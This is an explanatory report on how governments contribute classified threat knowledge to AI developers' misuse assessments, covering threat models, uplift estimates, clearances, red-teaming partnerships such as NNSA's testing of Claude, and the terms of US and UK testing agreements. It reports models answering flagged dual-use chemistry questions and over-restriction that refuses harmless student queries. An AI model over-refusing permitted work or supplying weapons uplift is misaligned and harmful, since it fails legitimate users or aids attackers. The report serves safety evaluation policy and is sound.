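# How governments supply classified threat knowledge to AI developers' misuse assessments

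## What misuse assessments are and what governments know that developers do not

Anthropic, the US company that makes the chatbot Claude, wanted to know whether Claude could reveal nuclear weapons secrets. Its staff could not check this themselves, because nobody may legally tell them what the secrets are. So the company turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic says NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude in a secure environment.

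Other developers of large AI models have the same problem, and not only with nuclear weapons. Their misuse assessments study whether, and how much, a model would help people who want to cause serious harm. Much of this work concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and attacks on computer networks, and governments keep some of the relevant knowledge in each of these fields secret. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers, lists as an unsolved difficulty that information about some risks may be "closely guarded" and that a developer may neither employ nor have access to experts who can judge those risks.

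### Threat models

A misuse assessment starts with one or, more often, several written accounts of how misuse might happen. These are usually called threat models, though the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls them threat profiles. Each one describes who might misuse the model, what sequence of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what harm would follow. The developer then adds current obstacles, such as limits on who can buy certain materials, and estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

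A criminal gang that wants to extort money from a hospital by locking its computers has to find a flaw in the hospital's software, write code that exploits it, spread through the network, lock the records and collect a payment without getting caught. Security updates, backups and the police can stop or limit the attack. An AI model might help a lot with the code but less with hiding the money. The harm would be cancelled operations and perhaps deaths. A foreign state might use the same model to stay undetected in a power grid's computers for five years. The model would be just as good at finding flaws, but the attacker's other steps, the defences and the likely harm would almost all be different. This is why the institute tells developers to expect several threat models for a single capability.

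Usually a model helps with only some of the tasks in the chain. The rest may need a laboratory, a supplier, a way to deliver the weapon, or patience. The institute also reminds developers that existing controls on physical materials may affect the final risk more than anything a chatbot can tell a user.

### Uplift

The assessor wants to estimate uplift, which is how much using the model increases a person's chance of causing harm, compared with using only the tools they would otherwise have. For example, a chatbot that recites a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

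Suppose a plot has five steps, and an amateur has a 50% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 1% chance of completing the fifth. If the steps are independent, the plot succeeds about once in 1,600 attempts. A model that makes one of the easier steps certain doubles the chance of success, to one in 800. A model that raises the chance of completing the hard step to 10% increases it tenfold, to one in 160, even if the model helps with nothing else. Real steps depend on each other, and nobody has figures this exact. Still, an assessor who does not know which step is hard will struggle to tell alarming help from trivial help.

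Sources differ, perhaps only through loose wording, on what to compare the model with. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes uplift as the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows, which would include anything the user could have looked up in five minutes. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on testing AI systems, uses a stricter baseline, comparing the model with a "status quo" such as the internet. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants developers to account for every tool the attacker already has, including older AI models. That seems the right baseline for judging one release, but each model then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many small uplifts can add up to a large one that doesn't appear in any single assessment.

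Uplift is hard to measure. The simplest method is to give the model exam questions. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, did this for chemistry with the US government's model-testing unit. Their benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. FedScoop reports that the models were generally right about half the time, with the best near 67%, and that they mostly answered even when they identified a question as risky. These results are useful, but exam questions alone cannot show how far a beginner would get in a laboratory.

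Red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system do harm, gets closer. Closer still is a human uplift study, a trial that compares people who have the model with people who have only the usual tools. These trials have problems of their own. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners and found methodological difficulties at every stage of the work. The US government has no settled method either. It put out a first draft on the subject, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only in late November 2026, and is taking comments until February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the current administration's preferred term for AI.)

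### What governments know

Governments have built weapons, and they spy on people who want them, break into computers themselves, and investigate failed plots. This work gives them knowledge that could be useful in a threat model and that developers mostly cannot get.

The United States has designed and produced nuclear weapons for about eighty years. People who have done that work know which published accounts are wrong and which step looks easy on paper but takes a competent team years. Some of this knowledge is in secret reports, and some exists only in engineers' memory and practical skill. The country gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969 but still has the old records and defensive research. This experience helps in assessing the chain of tasks, the obstacles and, more basically, whether the model's answer is correct. A developer's staff can read a confident paragraph from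 Claude about weapon design but may be unable to tell whether it is a workable recipe or nonsense.

Intelligence agencies know something about who malicious actors are and what they are trying to do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to consider these actors' motives, willingness and capacity, and how many of them there may be. A company can watch for suspicious conversations on its own service, but it has no informants inside armed groups and does not intercept phone calls, so its assessment of these actors is bound to be partly guesswork.

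In computer security, the secret knowledge includes flaws that an agency has found in widely used software and not reported to the maker, along with methods for exploiting them. If a model under test finds an unfamiliar way into a network, the developer can check that it works, but may be unable to tell whether the method is long known or was until recently limited to two or three states.

Failed plots are valuable because they show where people get stuck. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but it killed no one when it sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993. That case is public, but police and intelligence services have reason to keep others secret, since publishing a file might expose an informant or show the next group which mistakes to avoid.

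Classified knowledge does not automatically make an assessment better. A weapons laboratory knows how a well-funded state builds a bomb, which may be a poor guide to what a few amateurs with a chatbot would attempt. Agencies also have an interest in their classified knowledge being seen as valuable. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Wendin Smith of NNSA called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". One would expect NNSA to say this, though it is probably true of nuclear weapons.

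Developers know things that agencies do not, including how they trained the model, what it can do without its safeguards and how people use it. A government expert who tests only the public version, with no help from the company, may badly underestimate what a determined user could get out of it.

### Classification, clearance and need to know

Governments restrict classified information by law to people with a clearance and a need to know it. The US government labels it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much damage a leak could do. A separate, stricter law also covers nuclear weapons information.

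A clearance is the government's formal decision that it can trust a person with information up to a given level. Officials make it after looking into things like the person's past, finances and foreign ties. The person must also have a need to know, which means that whoever holds the information has decided that the person's job requires it. Someone with a Top Secret clearance for work on submarines cannot read about biological weapons out of curiosity. A company therefore cannot get the threat information it lacks just by hiring a few engineers who hold clearances from earlier jobs.

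Controlled unclassified information is less restricted than classified information. Readers need no clearance, but holders may share it only under set rules. A Department of Defense handbook on nuclear matters covers one type, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. A document's classification level can matter as much to a developer as its contents, because engineers cannot use information they are not allowed to read. NNSA wrote its list of warning signs for spotting worrying nuclear conversations at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive.

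### The US bodies involved

The companies' main point of contact in the US government is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (the Center), formerly the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of their models. The office is small for this job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at $10 million a year and adds that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

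Other agencies hold most of the classified information, and the Center draws on it through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of agency experts that the Center chairs. NNSA's specialists know nuclear weapons because the agency maintains the US stockpile. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, is a member of the taskforce, and the NSA's director decides which AI models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability.

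### Four ways of contributing

A company that announces it is "working with" one of these agencies could mean any of four things.

The agency may share secret facts by briefing employees who hold clearances or showing them documents. The company can then use what it has learned on every model it builds. This is the most valuable contribution for the developer, but also the one an agency has most reason to avoid, since each new person who learns the facts could leak them. NNSA's list of warning signs is a weaker form of this sharing. The company could keep the list and build with it, though NNSA presumably had to leave out the most sensitive details.

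Governments can also lend experts, who keep the classified facts to themselves. A weapons specialist can tell a tester to drop one question and press harder on another without explaining why, and the tester has to trust the advice. The TRAINS Taskforce uses a similar arrangement among government agencies. Its members have agreed to lend expertise, equipment and resources to joint tests and risk assessments, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. How much developers learn from this work depends on how much the agencies pass on.

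An agency can also test a model itself, in secret, and report a result. NNSA began this way with Claude. Anthropic told Axios that it believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment, and it did not disclose the findings. Such a report can give the developer very little information, perhaps only that a problem exists in some area. It also goes out of date when the developer releases a new model. NNSA started with Claude 3 Sonnet, but Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet within months, and the testers had to test that model too. If Anthropic had known the underlying facts, it could have rerun the test itself.

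Finally, the government buys AI for its own use, including military use, and press coverage tends to confuse this with testing. In the week before the NNSA tests became public, Anthropic had launched a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to supply Claude to US intelligence agencies, while Scale AI had adapted Meta's Llama model for the defence sector. The Energy Department is both a tester and a user. Anthropic describes plans for Claude to draw on fifty years of the department's research, and mentions the earlier nuclear work with NNSA as part of the same partnership. The technical arrangements also overlap, since Anthropic relied on its existing partnership with Amazon to prepare Claude for government use. But a customer wants to know whether the model does the customer's work well. If an intelligence agency finds that Claude summarises foreign newspapers well, Anthropic still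 doesn't learn what Claude would tell someone who wants to build a bomb.

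## Deciding where secret knowledge would change a threat model

An agency will not brief a company on everything it knows, so the company has to ask for specific information, which is hard when it doesn't know what the agency knows. One way to handle this is to build the threat model from open sources first. The assessor gives each part of it a best guess and a range, recalculates the result at both ends of each range, and looks for parts where the decision about the AI model would change. If the AI model would be safe to release at either end, learning the true value does not justify getting a security clearance. Where the decision would change, the assessor can ask whether anyone in government is likely to know the value, though sometimes nobody does.

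*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) splits one threat into parts that can be examined this way. It estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker, or a very small group, starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Its six inputs are the number of people with relevant training, the share of them who could make a virus, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Universities publish figures on graduates, and researchers can test laboratory skill in an open trial, but police and intelligence services may well know more than Righetti about how many people try and how many get caught. He guesses that about three in ten million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try each year. The model multiplies its inputs, so if files on foiled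 plots showed that people try ten times as often as he thinks, his estimate would also rise about tenfold. Secret files would probably help much less with the number of deaths, where his range runs from 100,000 to 10 million.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals try ten times a year to damage a water company's equipment through its computers. They have to get into the office network (a chance of 0.5), obtain an administrator's password (0.4), cross from the office network to the system that controls the pumps (0.1), and do damage before the staff notice (0.5). Each chance applies only to attackers who have completed the previous steps, so the assessor can multiply them to get 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1 incidents a year, or one a decade. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds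 nine models of real types of attack in much the same way, and also multiplies by the damage each success causes.

If AI doubles the chance of crossing to the pumps, the total rises from 0.1 to 0.2 incidents a year. The crossing looks like the bottleneck, so the assessor will spend most of the testing budget on it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) lists finding such bottlenecks among the benefits of building a risk model.

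Now suppose that government investigators have investigated break-ins at many water companies and know that the chance of crossing is really 0.6. The baseline without AI is then 0.6 incidents a year. AI can add at most 0.4 incidents a year at this step, by making the crossing certain. The table gives this upper limit for each step, before and after the correction.

| Step | Chance, from open sources | Most that AI could add per year | Chance, after the correction | Most that AI could add per year |
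|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the office network | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Obtain a password | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Cross to the pump controls | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Do damage before staff notice | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The crossing has gone from the step where AI could do the most harm to the one where it could do the least, so effort should move to the other steps, above all to the password. With these numbers, the password becomes the bigger worry once the chance of crossing is above 0.4, so a cleared expert could help just by saying whether the chance is above or below that. The company doesn't need the figure of 0.6 or to know how the investigators found it.

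The correction should also make the assessor doubt the other numbers. At ten attempts and 0.6 expected incidents a year, the chance of ten years without an incident is about one in 500. If no pump incident has been reported in a decade, then there are fewer than ten attempts a year, another step is harder than it looks, or the victims have kept quiet. Someone in government may know which. If the investigators had instead reported forty attempts a year and left the estimates for each step unchanged, the expected number of incidents would have quadrupled. That could change whether the company releases the model, but not which tests it should run, because the steps would stay in the same order.

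Murray and colleagues used a cruder version of this reasoning to save their experts' time. They did not ask them about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time, since AI has little room to raise that rate.

### What is secret in each field

In the nuclear field, textbooks cover the physics and much of the history, while governments keep weapon designs and many details of how sites guard their material secret. An assessor without access to these secrets can miss a pathway altogether, because they have no way of knowing which questions their test leaves out. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, from February 2025, covers a tool that searches the web and writes reports. The tool correctly answered 74% of 87 difficult questions on nuclear and radiological topics, and OpenAI concluded that it could not meaningfully help anyone develop such weapons. But OpenAI's staff had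 used no classified information and no Restricted Data, which is US nuclear weapons information that is secret by statute from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The company acknowledged that this limited what it could assess, and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Energy Department.

Secret design knowledge often would not change the conclusion, though, because the builder still needs nuclear material. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for AI developers, held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) names access to high-quality material, not knowledge, as the main bottleneck. Some critics doubt that chatbots matter for nuclear weapons at all. The workshops looked at theft of material and sabotage of plants, and avoided weapon design, which would have required highly classified information. Secrecy was still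 a problem, because sites do not publish their weak points. Without realistic threat information, developers struggle to describe pathways, design tests or set thresholds. The Forum believes that nuclear security experts can describe credible threats without revealing the sensitive details, and such a description would have been enough in at least the water company example.

A company whose staff don't know where the secrets begin will probably also restrict too much and refuse to help engineering students with harmless topics. Government knowledge reduces this error but does not remove it. The monitoring program Anthropic built from NNSA's warning signs still flagged people who were only discussing news from the Middle East.

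Much more of biology is public, because medicine depends on scientists publishing their methods. Governments mostly keep secret who is trying to make biological weapons, how far they have got, and where earlier efforts failed. The State Department's yearly report on arms treaties found that China's military was using AI in biological and toxin research with potential military applications, according to The Washington Times (2025). An earlier edition kept further information on the Chinese programme in a classified annex (The Washington Times, 2022). A developer who reads the public version learns that there is a state to worry about, but not where its scientists are stuck, which would be more useful for the threat model.

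So a biological assessment can easily get the bottleneck wrong. It may concentrate on laboratory skill because tests can measure that, when people who have read the secret files know that most groups fail at something else. It can also miss whole pathways. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, complain that companies and their advisers fixate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states, organised groups and agents that do not spread from person to person. They argue for a partnership between companies and governments, and offer little evidence about what companies test in private. Righetti's model does fit their description, though he warns that anthrax and state programmes need separate analysis. Makers of specialised biology software also need security experts to tell them which threats to guard against before they can sensibly restrict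 access, according to EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025).

Some of the biological evidence is missing because nobody has produced it, not because it is secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a realistic trial of AI help with weapons could break national security laws or weapons treaties, so researchers test harmless stand-ins such as growing low-risk bacteria. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive a common numerical danger threshold for biology but gave up because the evidence was too thin, a problem that a security clearance would not necessarily have solved.

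Chemical weapons share their chemistry with medicines and pesticides, and most of that chemistry is publicly available. Governments know more than the public about how states that break the rules make and hide their weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that the State Department believes Russia keeps an undeclared chemical weapons programme and used such weapons against Alexei Navalny and Sergei Skripal. A developer can't learn from this public account which steps a chatbot might make easier. Hersman and Nelson write that making sarin involves an entirely different set of steps from making a virus, so a company that tests only for pandemic risk may miss the chemical pathway.

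In chemistry, the more frequent mistake is probably misjudging whether work is harmless or dangerous, because the same procedure can serve either purpose. FedScoop reports that AI models and experts differed significantly in how serious they rated the questions in DualChem, which covers such procedures. Scale's researchers also expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. A secret fact could settle some of these cases, for example by showing that a weapons programme relied on a procedure that looks routine, or that an alarming procedure is known not to lead to a weapon.

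Computer security is the most open of the four fields. Security companies publish accounts of attacks, and MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' methods from which Murray and colleagues took their steps. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, considers the channels for sharing information more developed here than in biology, at least for unclassified material. Public figures for the damage are still rough. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, while victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Classified files are unlikely to close that gap, because many victims tell nobody.

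Secrecy matters more for attacks by states. Murray and colleagues model these only in broad stages, because the methods are "often unknown or highly varied". The likely error is misidentifying the bottleneck. An assessor might mark a step as hard because criminals struggle with it, when some state solved it years ago using a software flaw that it never reported.

### Developers' own evidence

Developers can object that they often know more than the agencies do, because they see misuse of their models that governments mostly don't. In an answer published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it looks for abuse with automated filters, content review and human analysis, and builds what it learns into its models' defences. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations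 and extort them. In November it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used the same tool against about thirty targets and broken into a few.

An assessor can learn from such cases, but not from old weapons files, which steps attackers actually hand over to a model. Outside researchers use this evidence too. Murray and colleagues took their starting list of attack types from a study of incidents collected by Google's Threat Intelligence Group and its security firm, Mandiant.

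The usual reply is that companies and governments see different people. A company sees its own customers, but it has no record of conversations with a downloaded open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computer. It also has no record of a state laboratory that uses its own AI, or of a group that has not yet thought of using a chatbot. An agency's informants might know of any of them, but Hersman and Nelson point out that governments lack data on suspicious users.

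This reply works better for weapons than for computer attacks. By Anthropic's account, the November case was a state operation, which is supposed to be the government's area, yet the company caught it. Network attacks are also common enough for a company to see patterns. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare, and a few unusual ones can't show how many people are serious about building a bomb.

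For the water company, the developer's logs would show which steps attackers bring to the model, and the investigators' files would show how often attackers get through without it. An assessor who used only the logs might overlook a step that nobody asks about, perhaps because it is easy or because no customer has got that far yet. Using both kinds of evidence requires both sides to share, which they can't always do. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from a Georgetown University research centre, favours sharing cyber threat information in both directions but accepts that sharing some intelligence would reveal its sources or methods.

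### How much depends on the experts

Someone still has to turn the facts into numbers. AI misuse has few precedents to count, so *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* argues that early risk models must rely heavily on expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses this method for power plants. In the version that Murray and colleagues used, each expert first works alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again.

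Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change the risk from a ransomware attack on a small business, in which criminals lock the victim's files and demand payment. Although ransomware is among the best-documented computer crimes, the nine varied widely on how much AI would increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. They agreed more closely on the chance of completing each step, though this may only be because a probability cannot exceed one. One expert gave an estimate with AI's help that was a third of the estimate without it, apparently having ignored the baseline. The researchers also had Claude imitate five experts. The human panel's estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than Claude's, in some cases more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers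 for decisions yet. Anterola and colleagues used no panel for their cyber model and chose illustrative success chances and attack volumes themselves.

Biological estimates depend on the choice of expert at least as much. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people for the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of them put it at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher. A developer could get a reassuring or an alarming estimate by choosing which experts to ask.

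Medians seem to vary less. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median of 46 experts for a similar event was also 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities. Righetti, who counts only lone attackers and tiny groups, estimates that the risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and the eleven people who reviewed his report estimate a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the reviewers were responding to his analysis and his 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%.

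Parry and colleagues could also check some predictions against the results of a trial. Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks, some using chatbots and the internet and others only the internet. The median forecast was that 27% of the chatbot group would succeed, but only 5.2% did, which was not significantly different from the 6.6% in the internet-only group. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%, while superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast 16%. The panels were small. The chatbots dated from mid-2025, so the trial is a poor guide to what current models can do for a novice.

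Even so, cleared experts may misjudge beginners just as the virologists did. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 AI risk experts, similarly cautions that people chosen for their knowledge may give less reliable probabilities than practised forecasters, and that those who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues.

It therefore seems better to ask cleared specialists about things they have seen, such as which of two steps stopped more groups, and to let a mixed panel set the probabilities. The panel can use only what the specialists are allowed to tell it. The specialists should also look for attack routes missing from the model, because the panel's stated uncertainty won't reveal them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that an expert's confidence range covers only what the expert is unsure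 of within the model. If the assessor left out a route that attackers use, the experts can agree closely on a wrong estimate.

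## Choosing a government partner and agreeing terms

Once a developer knows which secret facts could change its threat model, it has to find someone in government who knows them and is willing to help. It can go to a group of agencies, to one agency or laboratory with the right specialists, or to an allied country's testing institute. For a narrow question, such as whether a model's answers about warhead design are correct, the best partner is the agency that knows the answer, which is why Anthropic went to NNSA. A developer with many questions, or one that can't tell which agency could answer them, is better off with a group of agencies. An allied institute can give a second opinion based on different secrets, but in September 2026 the White House asked two American companies to let US testers go first.

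### The TRAINS Taskforce

The Center set up the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024 and chairs it. NIST listed the other founding members as the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cyber defence agency, CISA; and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. Their tasks are to develop new tests and benchmarks and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. This work covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, computer security, critical infrastructure such as power grids, and conventional military capabilities.

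These members could fill many of the gaps in a developer's threat models. CISA, for example, helps the victims of break-ins, so an assessor with a question about attacks on water companies would probably start there. The founding members cover failed plots less well, because they did not include the FBI, which investigates such plots inside the United States, or the CIA. Either may have joined since. NIST reports that participants came from more than 10 agencies by May 2026, but it does not name the newcomers. There may be as few as three, since the group had eight founding members if we include the Commerce Department and count the NSA, CISA and the Pentagon's AI office separately from their departments.

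A developer can't tell from a list of agencies which people will take part. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories, chose Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist who leads its subcommittee on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Judging by those roles, they are experts on AI, not weapons. They can presumably find a colleague who knows about plutonium or pathogens, but the developer may have to ask them to.

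The taskforce's findings, budget and rules are not public, so a developer can't look up whether an agency must supply experts when the taskforce needs them, or whether one member can stop the others from passing a warning to the company. Members lend their own staff and equipment, so a specialist's regular job may well take priority over taskforce work.

### The Center's agreements with developers

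A company signs a voluntary agreement with the Center rather than joining TRAINS, and the Center can then bring in evaluators from other agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign, in August 2024. Each signed a memorandum of understanding, a type of document that *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The table compares the two government announcements, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* and *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

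| Term | OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | The agreements support it |
| Feedback | From the Center, in close collaboration with the British institute | From evaluators across government, through TRAINS |
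| Other aims | Joint research on measuring and reducing risks | Targeted research, information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and a clear view of AI capabilities and international competition |

OpenAI and Anthropic probably have terms like those in the right-hand column by now. NIST wrote in May 2026 that the new deals built on earlier partnerships that had been renegotiated. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. Nextgov/FCW, in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, instead took NIST to mean earlier agreements with the three new signatories.

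Testers need a model without its safeguards because a refusal is ambiguous. If the public version declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, it may be unable to, or it may have been trained to refuse. Testers can remove the safeguards to find out what the model can answer, then repeat the questions with the safeguards on to see how well they work. NIST's "frequently" implies that some developers, or some tests, don't include a version without safeguards. An agency that gets only the protected version should say so when it reports a reassuring result.

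A weapons specialist can't type classified information into a chatbot on a company's ordinary servers. Without a secure copy of the model, the specialist has to leave out the questions that only the government could ask. Nextgov/FCW reported that the models will be tested in classified environments. NIST says only that the agreements support such testing, which doesn't mean they require it. The share of tests that take place in classified environments is not public.

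The feedback arrangement matters most for a misuse assessment and is also the least clear. NIST writes that evaluators from across government regularly provide feedback through TRAINS, but does not specify whether the developer gets all of it, a summary, or only what the Center decides to pass on. If most of it stays inside the government, the agreements would hardly improve developers' threat models, though they would considerably improve the government's understanding of AI models.

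By May 2026 the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. If all of these took place under the agreements, that is about two a month since August 2024, which is a lot for such a small office. The number doesn't show how deep the tests went, since an afternoon of chemistry questions and a month of work by NSA specialists might each count as one evaluation. NIST has not broken the total down by field, by whether the testing was classified, or by whether it came before or after release, and several evaluations may concern the same model.

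NIST published only summaries of these deals, and the details of the May 2026 deals later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, as Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters. The summaries do not disclose how long before release a company hands over its model, how long the testers keep it, who receives the results, or what the Center does if it finds something alarming. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* adds that, under its own deal, the company will work with NIST on shared datasets and more reproducible ways of probing models for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse. It does not mention any transfer of secret knowledge.

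Requests to the government for more information have had little success. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. But in November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents about the administration's voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

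Some secrecy about these agreements is reasonable. Companies would hesitate to hand over unreleased models if publishing the terms exposed their plans, and a list of what the testers look for could help someone avoid detection. But an attacker would probably gain little from knowing that testers get a model for three weeks, or that the company receives a written report afterwards.

### A single laboratory: OpenAI and Los Alamos

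Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designed the first atomic bombs, and a contractor now runs it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). In July 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the laboratory to study biology.

The aim was to measure how much a chatbot helps people at a laboratory bench. Earlier tests with GPT-4 had found mild uplift towards biological threats, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), but those tests used only written tasks and a text-only model. GPT-4o could also work with images and speech, so a beginner could point a camera at the equipment and ask what was wrong. OpenAI (2024) explained that someone can easily learn that a procedure calls for mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, and still fail to do it properly with real samples. Experts and novices were to carry out harmless standard tasks, such as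 putting foreign genes into an organism, growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge, as stand-ins for more complex tasks that could contribute to a weapon.

A year later the laboratory reported that people without expertise had used AI guidance to learn how to engineer *E. coli* to make insulin and how to purify it. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) concludes that AI can raise novices' skills for both good and malicious purposes. Its short summary gives no success rates and does not mention the experts who were part of the original plan. It also mentions no comparison group, so readers can't tell how well the novices would have done with a textbook or a search engine. Active Site's controlled trial, which also tested novices in a laboratory, found no significant benefit from chatbots.

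OpenAI contributed its models and explained how they work, while Los Alamos supplied technical expertise and designed the experiments. The laboratory also paid for the study from its own research programme and submitted it to its ethics board. This arrangement benefits a developer, which gets scientists, a working laboratory and a result that is more credible because the company did not pay for it. A developer could get much the same from a university, though, because companies have made insulin in *E. coli* since the early 1980s and neither partner mentioned classified information. Los Alamos noted that the Energy Department has "unique data" but did not say whether this study would use any of it.

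A partnership with a government laboratory can be narrow. By February 2025 OpenAI was already working with Los Alamos, one of the main US nuclear weapons laboratories, yet its nuclear assessment of its deep research tool used no Restricted Data. An agreement about biology doesn't entitle a company's staff to consult the laboratory's weapons designers, so the developer has to name the subject it needs help with as well as the institution.

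### An allied institute: Britain

Britain set up its testing institute in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The institute is a civilian office in the science ministry, so it depends on other parts of the government for classified information. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they announced that it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. They also gave it a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

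For a developer, this arrangement is much like TRAINS: it deals with one office, which specialist agencies support. It is not publicly known how much classified material the institute's tests use. Microsoft, which announced agreements with the British institute and the Center on the same day, writes that national security testing depends on expertise held by the two institutes "and the government agencies they work with", but it does not name the agencies. Its agreement with the British institute covers research on dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. The chatbot research does not require classified information.

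The case for working with a second government is that it has had different experiences. Scientists at the British defence laboratory identified the nerve agent used on Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, and may understand that family of poisons in ways their American colleagues do not. Two teams working separately are also less likely to overlook the same attack route. The US government seemed to agree in 2024, when the Center planned to work closely with the British in giving feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic. The May 2026 announcement does not mention Britain.

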